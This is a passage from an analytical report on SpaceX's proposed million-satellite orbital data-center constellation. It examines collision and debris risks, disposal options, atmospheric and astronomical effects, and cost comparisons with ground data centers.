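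SpaceX's collision-risk threshold for Starmind is 1 in 100,000, Converge Digest reports, citing the January application. SpaceX shares its satellites' predicted positions about once an hour so that other operators can plan around them.

According to its May letter, SpaceX's satellites made an average of about 40 maneuvers each in 2025. How that number grows depends on what Starmind's satellites meet:

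| Assumption | Maneuvers per satellite per year | Maneuvers by a million satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate as in 2025 | 40 | 40 million a year, or 1.3 a second |
| Twice the rate, because of more debris | 80 | 80 million a year, or 2.5 a second |
| 100 times the rate, because satellites do not keep to assigned places | 4,000 | 4 billion a year, or 127 a second |

The last row follows from a warning by astronomer Jonathan McDowell in Scientific American's *SpaceX plans to launch one million satellites*. With 100 times as many satellites, each would pass close to 100 times as many others, so the total number of close approaches would rise 10,000-fold unless operators carefully controlled the satellites' positions. Satellites that had to maneuver 11 times a day to avoid collisions could hardly hold those positions.

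SpaceX can avoid most of this by spacing its satellites evenly within each ring, so the first two rows are more realistic. Even the figure in the first row may be too low, because tracked debris is densest between roughly 750 and 900 kilometers, well above most Starlink satellites, and larger satellites are easier to hit. Computers already plan these maneuvers, so millions a year are possible, but each one changes the predictions that other operators rely on.

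Collision risks far too small to trigger a maneuver also add up. If each satellite had one encounter a year with a one-in-a-million chance of collision, a million satellites would have about one collision a year.

Satellites cannot dodge debris that nobody tracks. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026) reports that low orbits contain more than a million pieces between 1 and 10 centimeters across. It calculates that a one-kilogram object hitting at 10 kilometers per second carries more than 10,000 times the energy of a rifle shot. SpaceX is designing its satellites so that the chance of small debris preventing a planned disposal is below 1 in 10,000 over a satellite's life, compared with the FCC's limit of 1 in 100. That could still leave up to 100 disabled satellites in each generation of a million.

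### When a satellite stops responding

A working satellite can keep its place in the ring and move to avoid a collision. A dead one tumbles and slowly sinks through the orbits below it, so operators have to steer their satellites out of its path. Nobody can prevent a collision between two dead satellites.

Boley and colleagues estimate that about 1% of Starlink satellites fail in orbit. SpaceX told the FCC in March that it had only one inactive satellite in space. Both figures can be true because SpaceX counted only dead satellites still in orbit, and Starlinks fly low enough that air drag brings them down within a few years. At a 1% failure rate, a million Starmind satellites would produce 10,000 uncontrolled objects every five years.

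The danger depends heavily on altitude. SpaceX calculates that a dead satellite would fall out of its lower orbits in 1.2 to 1.9 years. The air is much thinner higher up, and scaling SpaceX's figures by typical air density gives roughly a decade at 700 kilometers and a century near 1,000. With 800,000 satellites above 600 kilometers, a 1% failure rate would leave about 24,000 dead ones there after 20 years. That is three-quarters of the number of objects now tracked in all orbits, including working satellites and debris.

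SpaceX estimates that each dead satellite in the lower orbits has a chance of between 2.7 and 7 in 10,000 of hitting a large object before it re-enters. These small risks add up across the 200,000 satellites there. If 1% of them failed, there would be nearly one collision, on average, in every five-year generation.

That calculation counts only the satellite's body and radiator, about 100 of its 800 square meters. SpaceX leaves out the solar array because its impact tests showed that thin arrays break into negligible pieces. But a spacecraft that flew through the array would hit several kilograms of material at orbital speed and could itself break up. Counting the full area would raise the collision risk about eightfold, to about 1 in 180 for a dead satellite at 585 kilometers, well above the usual limit of 1 in 1,000.

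The worst outcome is the Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which fragments from one collision cause others. The astrophysicist Adam Becker warned of "a cascading set of space junk collisions" in Grantham-Philips (2026), *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers*. Atmospheric drag would clear most fragments near 550 kilometers within years, but those near 1,000 kilometers could stay in orbit for centuries, so the higher groups of satellites pose most of the long-term risk.

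SpaceX accuses Amazon and Viasat of exaggerating the danger by assuming unreasonable failure rates. It plans to release satellites at low altitude first, so that faulty ones fall out of orbit quickly, and give each one a reliable propulsion system. This early testing will catch manufacturing defects, but a thruster could still wear out four years later.

### Safety limits meant for single satellites

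Shi and Christensen consider SpaceX's operation of Starlink state of the art, but they object to the rules, which set limits for each satellite without accounting for how the risks add up. If 99% of satellites leave orbit successfully, a constellation of 100 leaves one in orbit, while a constellation of a million leaves 10,000.

The FCC allows each re-entering satellite at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone with its debris. If 200,000 satellites re-entered each year and each just met that limit, they would cause about 20 casualties a year. SpaceX says the risk is zero because no piece will land with more than 15 joules of energy, roughly that of a one-kilogram weight dropped from chest height. It will have to show that this holds for a half-ton computer with metal cold plates. In 2024, a 2.5-kilogram piece of a Starlink satellite landed on a farm in Saskatchewan.

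The two authors wanted the FCC to grant the applications in part, refuse waivers and approve more satellites in phases. They also proposed a separate inquiry into the combined effects of very large constellations. SpaceX's offer to start small and the FCC's delay over the higher orbits partly address their concern. A license condition based on the whole constellation's risk would address it more directly, but reports of the order don't mention one.

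### Where old satellites would go

The FCC normally requires satellites in these orbits to re-enter within five years of finishing their work, GeekRadar reports. SpaceX has promised to send all its satellites below 600 kilometers back into the atmosphere. Each will keep enough propellant for at least 50 meters per second of speed change and about 60 avoidance maneuvers on the way down. The descent should take about three months, so a satellite would need only about ten avoidance maneuvers at the 2025 rate.

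For the higher satellites, SpaceX wants to choose between re-entry, a storage orbit around the Earth and an orbit around the Sun. The table estimates the cost for a three-ton satellite at 985 kilometers, using thrusters as efficient as Starlink's argon ones:

| Destination | Speed change | Propellant | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The atmosphere | 0.34 km/s | 40 kg | Crosses lower orbits and leaves metal in the air |
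| A storage orbit above 2,000 km | 0.46 km/s | 55 kg | Stays in orbit for thousands of years |
| An orbit around the Sun | 7.4 km/s | 780 kg | Uses a quarter of the satellite's mass |

A satellite at about 725 kilometers would need a third as much propellant to re-enter the atmosphere as to climb to a storage orbit. Sending satellites into orbit around the Sun looks far too expensive to do routinely.

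SpaceX argues that disposing of old satellites in other orbits "may be more reliable and sustainable than passive atmospheric reentry". The comparison is weak because a satellite with enough propellant to climb above 2,000 kilometers usually has enough to descend under power. Storing satellites above that altitude would keep their metal out of the atmosphere and avoid the crowded orbits below. But it would add as many as 160,000 satellites a year to a region where drag removes almost nothing. SpaceX has not explained how it would keep them from colliding after their propellant runs out.

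### What burning satellites leave in the air

If each satellite lasts five years, SpaceX would retire 200,000 a year. If all of them re-entered, one would burn up every two and a half minutes, and about 600,000 tons of hardware would come down each year. If only those below 600 kilometers re-entered, the annual total would be 40,000 satellites and 120,000 tons. By comparison, SpaceX brought down 260 Starlink satellites in the six months to May 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Controlled-Deorbit Report Discloses Decommissioning of 260 Starlink Satellites Over Six Months* (2026). Meteoroids bring roughly 10,000 to 15,000 tons of material into the atmosphere each year.

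When a satellite burns up, its metals turn to vapor and then to tiny particles, which slowly sink. *Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles* (Murphy et al., 2023) reports on samples taken in the stratosphere by a high-altitude aircraft. Before anyone had launched an orbital data center, about 10% of the larger sulfuric acid particles there already contained aluminum and other spacecraft metals.

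Aluminum oxide worries researchers because it can speed up the chlorine reactions that destroy ozone. *Potential Ozone Depletion From Satellite Demise During Atmospheric Reentry in the Era of Mega-Constellations* (Ferreira et al., 2024) used simulations to estimate that a 250-kilogram satellite leaves about 30 kilograms of aluminum oxide, which could take up to 30 years to reach the ozone layer. At the same ratio, Starmind would leave between 14,000 and 72,000 tons a year. The real amount could differ a lot because AI1 has an unusual mix of silicon, copper and aluminum. Nobody has measured how much ozone such particles would destroy.

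Besides starting small, SpaceX plans to compare measurements with computer models and time some re-entries so that scientists can observe them. These steps are useful, but if the particles take decades to reach the ozone layer, SpaceX could retire several generations of satellites before the main effect appeared, even with a gradual start. Regularly sampling the particles above the ozone layer would give an earlier warning.

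### Materials nobody will get back

Ars Technica's *SpaceX's orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste* (2026) raised a different objection in August, that a satellite's materials can't be recycled whether it burns up or goes into storage.

The computers alone would amount to about 100,000 tons a year, at half a ton each. This is less than 0.2% of the electronic waste the world produces, but it contains a higher share of advanced chips and refined metals than most. If AI1's solar cells used as much silver per watt as ordinary ones, the constellation would also lose about 300 tons of silver a year, around 1% of what mines produce.

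Recyclers recover less than a quarter of electronic waste through documented channels, so a ground data center would not necessarily do much better, although its owner could choose to recycle more. Shi and Christensen note that SpaceX's application mentions recycling and reusing satellites in space but gives few details. The concern about materials is real, but at this scale it is less serious than the risks to the atmosphere and to other satellites.

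### How bright the satellites would be

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, a scale on which lower numbers mean brighter objects and five magnitudes are a factor of 100.

The most alarming predictions are about something much larger than AI1. Marcy imagined orbital stations of 5 gigawatts each. With solar cells that are 25% efficient, each would need 15 square kilometers of panels, a square about 4 kilometers wide. Marcy then took the brightness of today's Starlinks, which have about 105 square meters of solar panels, and scaled it up by area. By this estimate, each station would have a magnitude between −5.5 and −7, brighter than Venus, and would look almost as wide as the full Moon. Dozens of them would form a chain across the sky for about 90 minutes after sunset and before sunrise.

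These numbers don't apply to Starmind, because a 4-kilometer station has about 19,000 times the area of one of SpaceX's satellites. Marcy also overestimates how long a station would hide a star, giving several seconds in one place and minutes in another. At orbital speed, a 4-kilometer station would normally pass in front of a star in about half a second.

By the same method, a satellite of the right size, 800 square meters, would be about 2.2 magnitudes brighter than a current Starlink, or between magnitude 3.8 and 5.3. People could see it without a telescope. To reach its target of magnitude 7, which is barely visible, SpaceX would have to make the satellite 5 to 19 times dimmer than this scaling predicts.

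Boley and colleagues used SpaceX's figures for the orbits and satellite area. They treated each satellite as a gray sphere that reflects 20% of the sunlight falling on it, which matched early Starlinks fairly well. They calculated that at six on a winter evening, an observer 30 degrees from the equator would have about 79,000 satellites brighter than magnitude 5 well above the horizon, compared with 470 stars. Inside the polar circles, part of the rings would stay in view throughout the winter night.

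Boley and colleagues' count includes all 1.2 million satellites and assumes no special effort to dim them, so it shows an outcome SpaceX has to prevent, not the likely one. Recent Starlinks are much fainter than the gray-sphere model predicts. But Boley and colleagues note that operators have backed away from the magnitude-7 goal before, and that SpaceX has told the FCC its satellites might grow to 1,500 square meters.

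Professional telescopes would still lose parts of their images if the satellites met the target. *Large or bright satellite constellations* (Hainaut, 2026) simulated a million satellites over observatories in Chile more than an hour and a half after sunset. At magnitude 7, a camera on the Very Large Telescope would lose 6% to 16% of each five-minute image to satellite trails. The Rubin Observatory, with its shorter exposures, would lose 1% to 3%.

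Rubin's detectors are especially sensitive to satellites brighter than magnitude 7, which leave extra ghost trails across an image. If the satellites were magnitude 6, losses would rise to 39% of an image taken straight overhead and all of an image taken lower in the sky. At magnitude 5, Rubin would lose most of its observations. Hainaut advises keeping the world's total below about 100,000 satellites, even if all are fainter than magnitude 7. The simulation spreads the dawn-dusk satellites over many orbits, which exaggerates losses late at night. Its estimates are more reliable near twilight, when astronomers search for asteroids approaching from the Sun's direction.

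Satellites in the Earth's shadow can also reflect moonlight. *The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites* (2026) warns that orbital data centers could affect observations all night, but again assumes panels 4 kilometers wide. An 800-square-meter satellite would reflect about 1/20,000 as much light.

The American Astronomical Society responded to the license on November 25 by warning that it would undermine "decades of federal investment in astronomical facilities" and the public's enjoyment of the night sky, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. GeekRadar adds that the society expects large satellites in high orbits to stay bright for longer and is concerned about their heat. Making a satellite less reflective does not help infrared telescopes, which can detect a warm radiator even in complete darkness.

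SpaceX says it is testing ways to shade the satellites and turn their bright surfaces away from the Earth. It is also working with the National Science Foundation on guidelines for infrared, which has no accepted limit yet. In response to concerns about radio astronomy, it says its backup transmitters will normally be off. This addresses intentional signals but not the faint radio noise that powerful electronics emit unintentionally, which Boley and colleagues also expect to cause trouble.

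### Signs of safe operation

The first measure is the share of all launched satellites that SpaceX loses control of. Counting only dead satellites still in orbit would miss those that have already burned up. For the higher orbits, SpaceX should aim to lose control of fewer than 1 in 1,000 satellites over their full lifetimes. To show this with 95% confidence, about 3,000 satellites would have to complete their lives with no loss of control.

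SpaceX must tell the FCC every six months how often its satellites maneuvered to avoid close approaches, according to GeekRadar. The trend matters most. The satellites' spacing is working if the number of maneuvers per satellite stays near 40 as the constellation grows, but the orbits are becoming too crowded if that number doubles each time the constellation does.

Independent observers can measure the first prototype's brightness as soon as it flies. The International Astronomical Union's limit is magnitude 7 up to 550 kilometers and gets stricter with height, reaching about 7.7 at 1,000 kilometers. Satellites should meet this limit while climbing and descending as well as in their working orbits. Boley and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the satellites would be in transit at any time.

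SpaceX plans for a disposal success rate above 99%, but even 99.9% would leave 1,000 satellites behind in each generation of a million. Evidence about disposal will come last, because a satellite launched in late 2027 would not normally retire until 2032. By then, SpaceX would need to be launching tens of thousands of satellites a year to meet its 2035 deadline. SpaceX could provide this evidence sooner by bringing down some healthy prototypes early and publishing how many reached the atmosphere, how long they took and whether any pieces survived to the ground.

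## Making orbit cheaper than the ground

SpaceX will have to replace each satellite after about five years, so computing in orbit has to pay for itself quickly. The owner of an orbital data center has no electricity bill, needs no land and does not have to wait for a grid connection, but has to pay for rockets, satellites with their own power and cooling systems, and chips that nobody can repair. Chips are the largest expense both in orbit and on the ground, and they cost about the same in each, so leaving them out of a comparison makes the cost gap look wider than it is.

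### One kilowatt for five years

The simplest comparison is between the cost of launching a kilowatt of computing and the cost of powering it on the ground. SpaceX lists AI1 at 70 kilowatts per ton, so each kilowatt needs about 14.3 kilograms of satellite. On the ground, a kilowatt of computing running for five years uses about 43,800 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $2,600 at 6 cents each.

A Falcon 9 launch costs roughly $3,600 per kilogram, according to *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal* (Fernholz, 2026). Michigan Public puts the current launch cost at about $1,000 per kilogram and reports that Google thinks it must fall to $200 before data centers in space begin to make sense.

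| Launch cost per kilogram | Launch cost per kilowatt | Compared with five years of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| $3,600 | $51,000 | 20 times as much |
| $1,000 | $14,300 | 5 times as much |
| $200 | $2,900 | Slightly more |
| $50 | $700 | About a quarter |

The two costs are equal at $184 per kilogram. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a stock-listing document from June, SpaceX aims for Starship to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99% from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, to $185 or less. If Starship only just met this goal, launch would use up the whole saving on electricity and leave nothing to pay for the satellite.

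Andrew McCalip, a space engineer who built a widely used cost calculator, told Fernholz that satellites cost almost $1,000 per kilogram to make. At that price, 14.3 kilograms cost about $14,300, or $11,000 without the half-ton computer. Even with free launches, AI1 would cost at least four times as much as the electricity it saves. SpaceX would have to make the satellite for less than a fifth of McCalip's figure, or save on much more than electricity.

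### Adding the rest of the ground data center

A ground data center also needs a building, cooling equipment, a power connection, land and staff. Forethought estimates that a gigawatt of computing on the ordinary grid costs $37.6 billion over five years, of which $25.6 billion is for chips and other computer hardware. Orbit could save the remaining $12 billion, or $12,000 per kilowatt. That figure includes only a quarter of the building's cost, because Forethought expects the building to last 20 years.

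Dividing $12,000 by 14.3 kilograms gives $840 per kilogram to cover launch and satellite manufacture together. That is far more generous than $184, but it depends heavily on the satellite's mass and lifetime:

| Assumption | Kilograms per kilowatt | Break-even against electricity alone | Break-even against all ground costs except chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's published ratio, five years, 6 cents | 14.3 | $184/kg | $840/kg |
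| Same satellite, counting average power | 17.9 | $147/kg | $670/kg |
| Three-ton satellite, average power | 25 | $105/kg | $480/kg |
| A heavy satellite | 40 | $66/kg | $300/kg |
| SpaceX's ratio, three-year life | 14.3 | $110/kg | $500/kg |
| SpaceX's ratio, eight-year life | 14.3 | $295/kg | $1,340/kg |
| SpaceX's ratio, electricity at 10 cents | 14.3 | $307/kg | $960/kg |

The third row is probably the most realistic. SpaceX gave the FCC a mass of three tons, and customers pay for the 120 kilowatts that AI1 can sustain on average, not for its 150-kilowatt peak. Those two changes alone reduce the allowance by more than 40%.

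Electricity prices matter less. Each extra cent per kilowatt-hour adds about $440 to the five-year bill on the ground, which lets SpaceX spend about $31 more per kilogram at its published ratio. A heavy satellite could compete only if electricity on the ground were very expensive.

A longer life helps less than the table suggests, because old chips earn little. Philip Johnston of Starcloud told Fernholz that chips stop producing a return after five or six years, and radiation wears out cheap silicon solar cells in about the same time.

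### What a launch costs SpaceX

Published figures for today's launches range from $1,000 to more than $4,000 per kilogram, partly because some are prices charged to customers and others are closer to SpaceX's own cost. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* gives Falcon 9's list price as about $74 million, which is about $3,200 per kilogram if the rocket carries its maximum of 23 tons. But it can carry that much only when SpaceX discards the booster. For a flight with 28 Starlinks, which weigh about 17 tons, the same price would be $4,400 per kilogram. The $1,000 figure is probably closer to what SpaceX spends.

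The cost of launching on Starship depends mainly on how many times SpaceX can fly each rocket. Forethought assumes that a complete Starship costs $90 million to build, two-thirds of it for the booster, and that each flight costs another $5 million at first. If SpaceX threw away both stages after one flight, its own cost would be about $475 per kilogram. Using each booster for ten flights, but still throwing away the upper stage, would cut that to $228. Reusing both stages would save much more.

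Forethought's figures for full reuse assume 150 tons of cargo. The current Starship's design figure is 100 tons, and it could carry perhaps 60 tons to the near-polar orbits that get almost constant sunlight. Smaller loads raise the cost considerably:

| Flights per rocket | SpaceX's cost per flight | With 150 tons | With 100 tons | With 60 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $14 million | $93/kg | $140/kg | $233/kg |
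| 25 | $7.6 million | $51/kg | $76/kg | $127/kg |
| 50 | $4.8 million | $32/kg | $48/kg | $80/kg |
| 100 | $2.9 million | $19/kg | $29/kg | $48/kg |

SpaceX would therefore have to fly each Starship between 25 and 50 times, or enlarge the rocket, to launch satellites into the sunniest orbits for $100 per kilogram. It has reflown one Falcon 9 booster 34 times, but has not yet flown any Starship upper stage twice. The table also assumes little repair work between flights.

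Starship's launch **cost and price** could differ widely once it flies regularly. Fernholz cites economists at the consultancy Rational Futures, who expect SpaceX to charge outside customers only a little less than its best competitor. If Blue Origin sold a launch for $70 million, SpaceX could charge nearly as much for a Starship, or about $700 per kilogram with a 100-ton load. SpaceX's own cost would be $140 per kilogram once each rocket had flown ten times. Launching a satellite like AI1 would therefore cost a rival about $10,000 per kilowatt and Starmind $2,000.

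For most Starmind flights, SpaceX's own cost is a better measure than the price it could have charged another customer, because other customers could not fill that many flights. A gigawatt of AI1s weighs about 14,300 tons, nearly twice the 7,400 tons that SpaceX had put in orbit in total by March 2026. If customers were waiting for every Starship, the true cost of a Starmind flight would be the lost sale.

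### Why published estimates disagree

McCalip's calculator lets anyone compare a gigawatt of computing in orbit with a gigawatt on the ground. In February, according to Fernholz, its standard settings gave $42.4 billion for orbit, almost three times the ground cost. *Crunching the numbers* reports the calculator's ground figure as $15.9 billion, including five years of operation. Other estimates ask different questions, and most leave out the chips:

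| Estimate | What it compares | Result | Chips counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCalip's calculator | Building and running one gigawatt | Orbit costs 2.7 times as much | No |
| Google's study | Launch cost and ground power bills | Competitive near $200/kg | No |
| Turyshev | Launch plus satellite, and ground infrastructure | Competitive at $250–1,000/kg for both together | No |
| Forethought | All costs over five years | Competitive near $100/kg for launch | Yes |

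McCalip's ground total can't include chips, because it is $10 billion less than Forethought's estimate for the computer hardware alone. Adding that estimate, $25.6 billion, to both of McCalip's totals raises them to $68 billion in orbit and $41.5 billion on the ground. Orbit then costs 1.6 times as much as the ground instead of 2.7 times. The difference in dollars is the same, but a customer renting a working GPU also pays for the chips, so the smaller ratio applies.

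Google's $200 threshold is the most lenient. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compared the yearly cost of power from a Starlink satellite with what American data centers pay. The data centers pay $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt, according to Fernholz, while the satellite's power costs $14,700 at today's launch price. Fernholz describes the satellite figure as the cost of acquiring, launching and maintaining the spacecraft, but launch alone costs about that much. A current Starlink weighs about 20 kilograms per kilowatt, and the yearly figure comes from launching that weight at $3,600 per kilogram and spreading the cost over five years.

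At $200 per kilogram, launch would cost about $820 a year, well within the range of power costs on the ground. But building the satellite at McCalip's estimate of $1,000 per kilogram would add about $4,100 a year, pushing the total above the most expensive ground power. Google's threshold is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement for launch, but it does not show that an orbital data center would be competitive at that price.

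**Turyshev** does count the satellite, and sets this condition for orbit to compete:

(L + B) × m + communications + operations ≤ ground infrastructure

L is the launch cost per kilogram, B is the cost of building the satellite per kilogram, and m is its mass per kilowatt. The other terms are costs per kilowatt. Turyshev allows $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt for ground infrastructure and uses a satellite mass of 40 kilograms per kilowatt. Dividing the ground cost by the mass leaves $250 to $1,000 per kilogram for L and B together, before any spending on communications or operations. Falcon 9's launch price alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that. The $10,000 figure is less than half what Forethought allows for computer hardware, so it can't include today's chips.

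The result depends heavily on the assumed mass. With AI1's published 14.3 kilograms per kilowatt, Turyshev's allowance would rise to between $700 and $2,800 per kilogram. With a satellite mass of three tons and average power, it would be between $400 and $1,600 per kilogram. Much of the disagreement between Turyshev and SpaceX is therefore about how light the satellite can be.

**Forethought** provides the most complete comparison, with three versions of each kind of data center:

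| Type of data center | Cost of one gigawatt over five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, own solar power with gas as backup | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, off the grid with full battery storage | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg | $30.3 billion |

Even the best orbital case is only 19% cheaper than the grid, because the chips cost $25.6 billion whether they run in orbit or on the ground. The orbital cases also differ in server mass as well as launch cost. The two cheaper ones assume lighter servers, and the cheapest cuts their mass by more than half.

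Forethought is also optimistic about the cost of building satellites. In one of its scenarios, about 1,095 launches carrying 150 tons each put 4 gigawatts in orbit. That is about 41 kilograms per kilowatt, close to Turyshev's figure. But the $100 case leaves only $9,400 per kilowatt for everything except the computer hardware. After paying for launch, SpaceX would have well under $200 per kilogram to build the satellite, compared with almost $1,000 in McCalip's estimate. This difference explains most of the disagreement between Forethought and McCalip. Neither figure is absurd, since SpaceX already builds thousands of Starlinks a year and Starmind would need hundreds of times as much hardware. SpaceX has not published a manufacturing cost for AI1.

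Forethought's other two thresholds are for electricity alone. It finds that at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram, solar power in orbit costs the same as off-grid solar power on the ground. At about $50, orbital power would cost 2.5 to 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than any current source on the ground. But at $250 the complete data center still costs $10.6 billion more than one on the grid, so headlines that quote that price as the point where orbital data centers become cheaper are wrong by Forethought's own account.

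The consulting firm BCG estimates that orbit costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as the ground today, and thinks it is unlikely to compete on cost even if it becomes technically feasible at scale within five to ten years. McCalip's ratio is similar, but the two estimates could easily rest on different assumptions. AI1 would cost about $66,000 per kilowatt without chips and $91,000 with them, at Falcon 9's launch price and McCalip's manufacturing cost. The figure with chips is 2.4 times Forethought's ground cost, which also includes chips.

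Eric Berger wrote in Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (July 2026) that the full constellation would power tens of millions of GPUs, perhaps as many as 100 million. The launch cost depends heavily on the rocket. At 2.1 tons each, the satellites would cost $7.7 trillion to launch at Falcon 9's price, more than twice the $3.1 trillion that their computer hardware would cost at Forethought's rate. At $100 per kilogram, launching them would cost $214 billion, or 7% of the hardware cost.

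### What an idle chip costs

Expensive chips need to work nearly all the time. At Forethought's figure of $25,600 per kilowatt, the computer hardware costs ten times as much as five years of electricity. If chips in orbit do 10% less work than identical chips on the ground, the lost work cancels the saving on power.

AI1 could lose 10% in several ways:

- **Waiting:** A chip with a five-year working life loses 1.7% of it for every month spent in testing, on a launch pad or climbing to its final orbit.
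- **Shadow:** Pausing during the eclipse season costs about 4% of a year's computing.
- **Failures:** If 3% of the chips fail each year, the satellite loses an average of 7% of its computing over five years. At 9% a year, it loses 20%.
- **Low power:** Nvidia's Rubin computer would lose at least 13% of its top speed on AI1's original 150-kilowatt supply .

With one month of waiting, pauses in shadow and 3% annual failures, the satellite would deliver about 88% of what the same computer could do on the ground. Forethought allows for 9% annual losses by adding about 40% to the launches and satellite hardware, but it assumes the same spending on chips in orbit and on the ground. This is fair if owners on the ground also have to buy replacements for broken chips, but it makes orbit look too cheap by comparison if the manufacturer replaces those chips under warranty.

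A simple formula shows how much lost work orbit can afford. If a satellite delivers a fraction f of the computing that the same chips would do on the ground, and everything except the computer costs X per kilowatt, then orbit is cheaper when:

(25,600 + X) ÷ f < 37,600

X can be at most $8,240 if f is 90%, and at most $4,480 if f is 80%. At 68%, the limit falls to zero, and orbit would cost more than the ground even if launches and satellites were free.

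### What a head start is worth

The best argument for orbit may be speed, because a company that can't get electricity for its chips doesn't care much whether power costs 6 or 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Turyshev cites estimates that American data centers will need 17 to 46 more gigawatts of average power in 2028 than in 2023. That means adding 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts a year in places where data centers can use the power.

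SpaceX's stock-listing document gives an idea of what early access is worth. The AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs on the ground, or about $3,850 per GPU. If each GPU and its share of the server use 1.5 kilowatts, the rent is about $2,600 per kilowatt a month, roughly the price of five years of electricity.

At that rate, a kilowatt that starts a year early earns about $31,000. Setting aside a fifth of the computer's price for that year's use would leave about $25,600, enough to pay for building and launching an AI1 at a combined $1,800 per kilogram, many times Starship's target. But the rent reflects a shortage and would fall if enough new data centers opened on the ground or in orbit.

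Data centers on the ground can also avoid a slow grid connection by generating their own power. In Forethought's estimates, an off-grid data center with enough batteries to run on its own costs $4.9 billion more per gigawatt than one on the grid. One that combines solar panels with gas costs slightly less. Avoiding the grid is therefore worth at most $4,900 per kilowatt to a company that can get the equipment. Gas turbines have waiting lists of several years, which gives companies a reason to consider orbit, but turbine manufacturers can expand production.

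Building data centers on the ground is still faster. SpaceX brought the first cluster of its Colossus II data center online in 91 days, while it aims for its satellite factory to reach 1 gigawatt a year by late 2027. In Forethought's slower scenario, orbit adds about 4 gigawatts in 2031, compared with forecasts of perhaps 100 gigawatts of ground construction by 2030. The consultancy Bain & Company also thinks orbital data centers could begin to scale in the early 2030s. Until then, data centers on the ground will supply nearly all new computing, even if their construction is delayed.

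McCalip suggests a more modest advantage. SpaceX can keep building on the ground until permits or money limit it, then expand in orbit. This option makes Starmind valuable as insurance even if it costs somewhat more, but insurance would justify a few thousand satellites more easily than a million.

SpaceX's ability to build cheaply on the ground also makes orbit harder to justify. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft put the first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt ($2,700 per kilowatt), about a quarter of the industry benchmark. Adding five years of electricity brings the total to about $5,300 per kilowatt, less than half of Forethought's $12,000. The construction figure may leave out some power equipment, and SpaceX removed it from the later filing. But if it is roughly right, SpaceX's own data centers on the ground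 are the hardest for Starmind to beat on cost.

### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX is more cautious in its stock-listing documents than Musk is in his forecasts. The company wrote that its plans for orbital computing rely on "unproven technologies" and "may not achieve commercial viability". Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) first reported the warning in April, from an excerpt of the filing.

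American securities law requires such warnings, and they protect a company from lawsuits if its plans fail, so a general warning is weak evidence that SpaceX's managers expect Starmind to lose money. The June document says more specifically that AI satellites at scale "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling". Without it, SpaceX could still launch early satellites, but more slowly and at higher cost. The first AI1s could therefore work without showing that the business makes sense.

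In the same document, SpaceX predicts that orbit can "eventually achieve a lower cost" than data centers on Earth. It expects sunlight to lower its energy costs and its own chips to lower its hardware costs. But cheaper chips would do little to make orbit cheaper relative to the ground, because they would also lower the cost of SpaceX's data centers on Earth. An exception would be chips designed to run hot so that they need smaller radiators.

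The document also warns that the timing of SpaceX's goal of 100 gigawatts a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine". At Forethought's $35 billion per gigawatt, that much computing would cost $3.5 trillion a year. SpaceX estimates the entire market for AI infrastructure at $2.4 trillion.

By the same estimate, even the million licensed satellites, totaling 120 gigawatts, would cost $4.2 trillion for each five-year generation, or $840 billion a year. In August, SpaceX (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $7.8 billion and a net loss of $541 million. At that rate, its yearly revenue would cover less than two weeks of spending on the full constellation. Customers or investors would have to pay for almost all of it, and they would first need to see a much smaller number of satellites make a profit.

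### Where orbit starts to win

The break-even point is easiest to see for a single AI1. Suppose it weighs three tons, sustains 120 kilowatts and works for five years, and that the alternative is Forethought's grid-connected data center. The table shows the most that SpaceX could then spend on making the satellite, without its computer:

| SpaceX's launch cost | Launch cost per satellite | Delivers 100% of ground computing | Delivers 90% | Delivers 80% |
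|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50/kg | $150,000 | $1.29 million | $840,000 | $390,000 |
| $100/kg | $300,000 | $1.14 million | $690,000 | $240,000 |
| $200/kg | $600,000 | $840,000 | $390,000 | Cannot win |
| $500/kg | $1.5 million | Cannot win | Cannot win | Cannot win |

A reasonable target is a launch cost of $100 per kilogram and a satellite that costs less than about $700,000 without its computer. At McCalip's manufacturing cost of $1,000 per kilogram, that satellite would cost $2.5 million without its computer, so SpaceX would have to cut manufacturing costs by nearly three-quarters. If the satellite averaged 160 kilowatts, as Musk proposed in July, and weighed no more, the budget would rise from $700,000 to about $1 million.

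The target also depends on what the satellite replaces. If the alternative were an off-grid data center with full battery storage, SpaceX could spend about $1.2 million on an AI1 that delivers 90% of ground computing, with launch at $100 per kilogram. But if SpaceX could keep building on the ground at the cost implied by the deleted figure, no money would be left to build the satellite, even with launch at that price.

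A five-year life is close to the minimum a satellite needs for orbit to be cheaper than the ground. If chips on the ground work for five years, an otherwise perfect satellite has to last at least 3.4 years, even if launch and everything except the chips are free. At 90% of ground output, the minimum is 3.8 years. Both minimums would be slightly shorter in practice, because chips earn the most when they are new. With launch at $100 per kilogram and the rest of the satellite at $700,000, however, AI1 would need to work for the full five years.

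## Finding land and power on Earth meanwhile

SpaceX's main alternative to computing in orbit is to build more data centers on the ground. On July 22, 2026, the technology news site The Information, citing unnamed people, reported that SpaceX was preparing at least one large data center in Texas. Reuters' summary, *SpaceX plans Texas data center expansion, The Information reports* (Mehraj, 2026), gives no acreage or site names. The only indication of size is that SpaceX wanted to match or exceed the roughly 1 gigawatt of computing it already had around Memphis, Tennessee.

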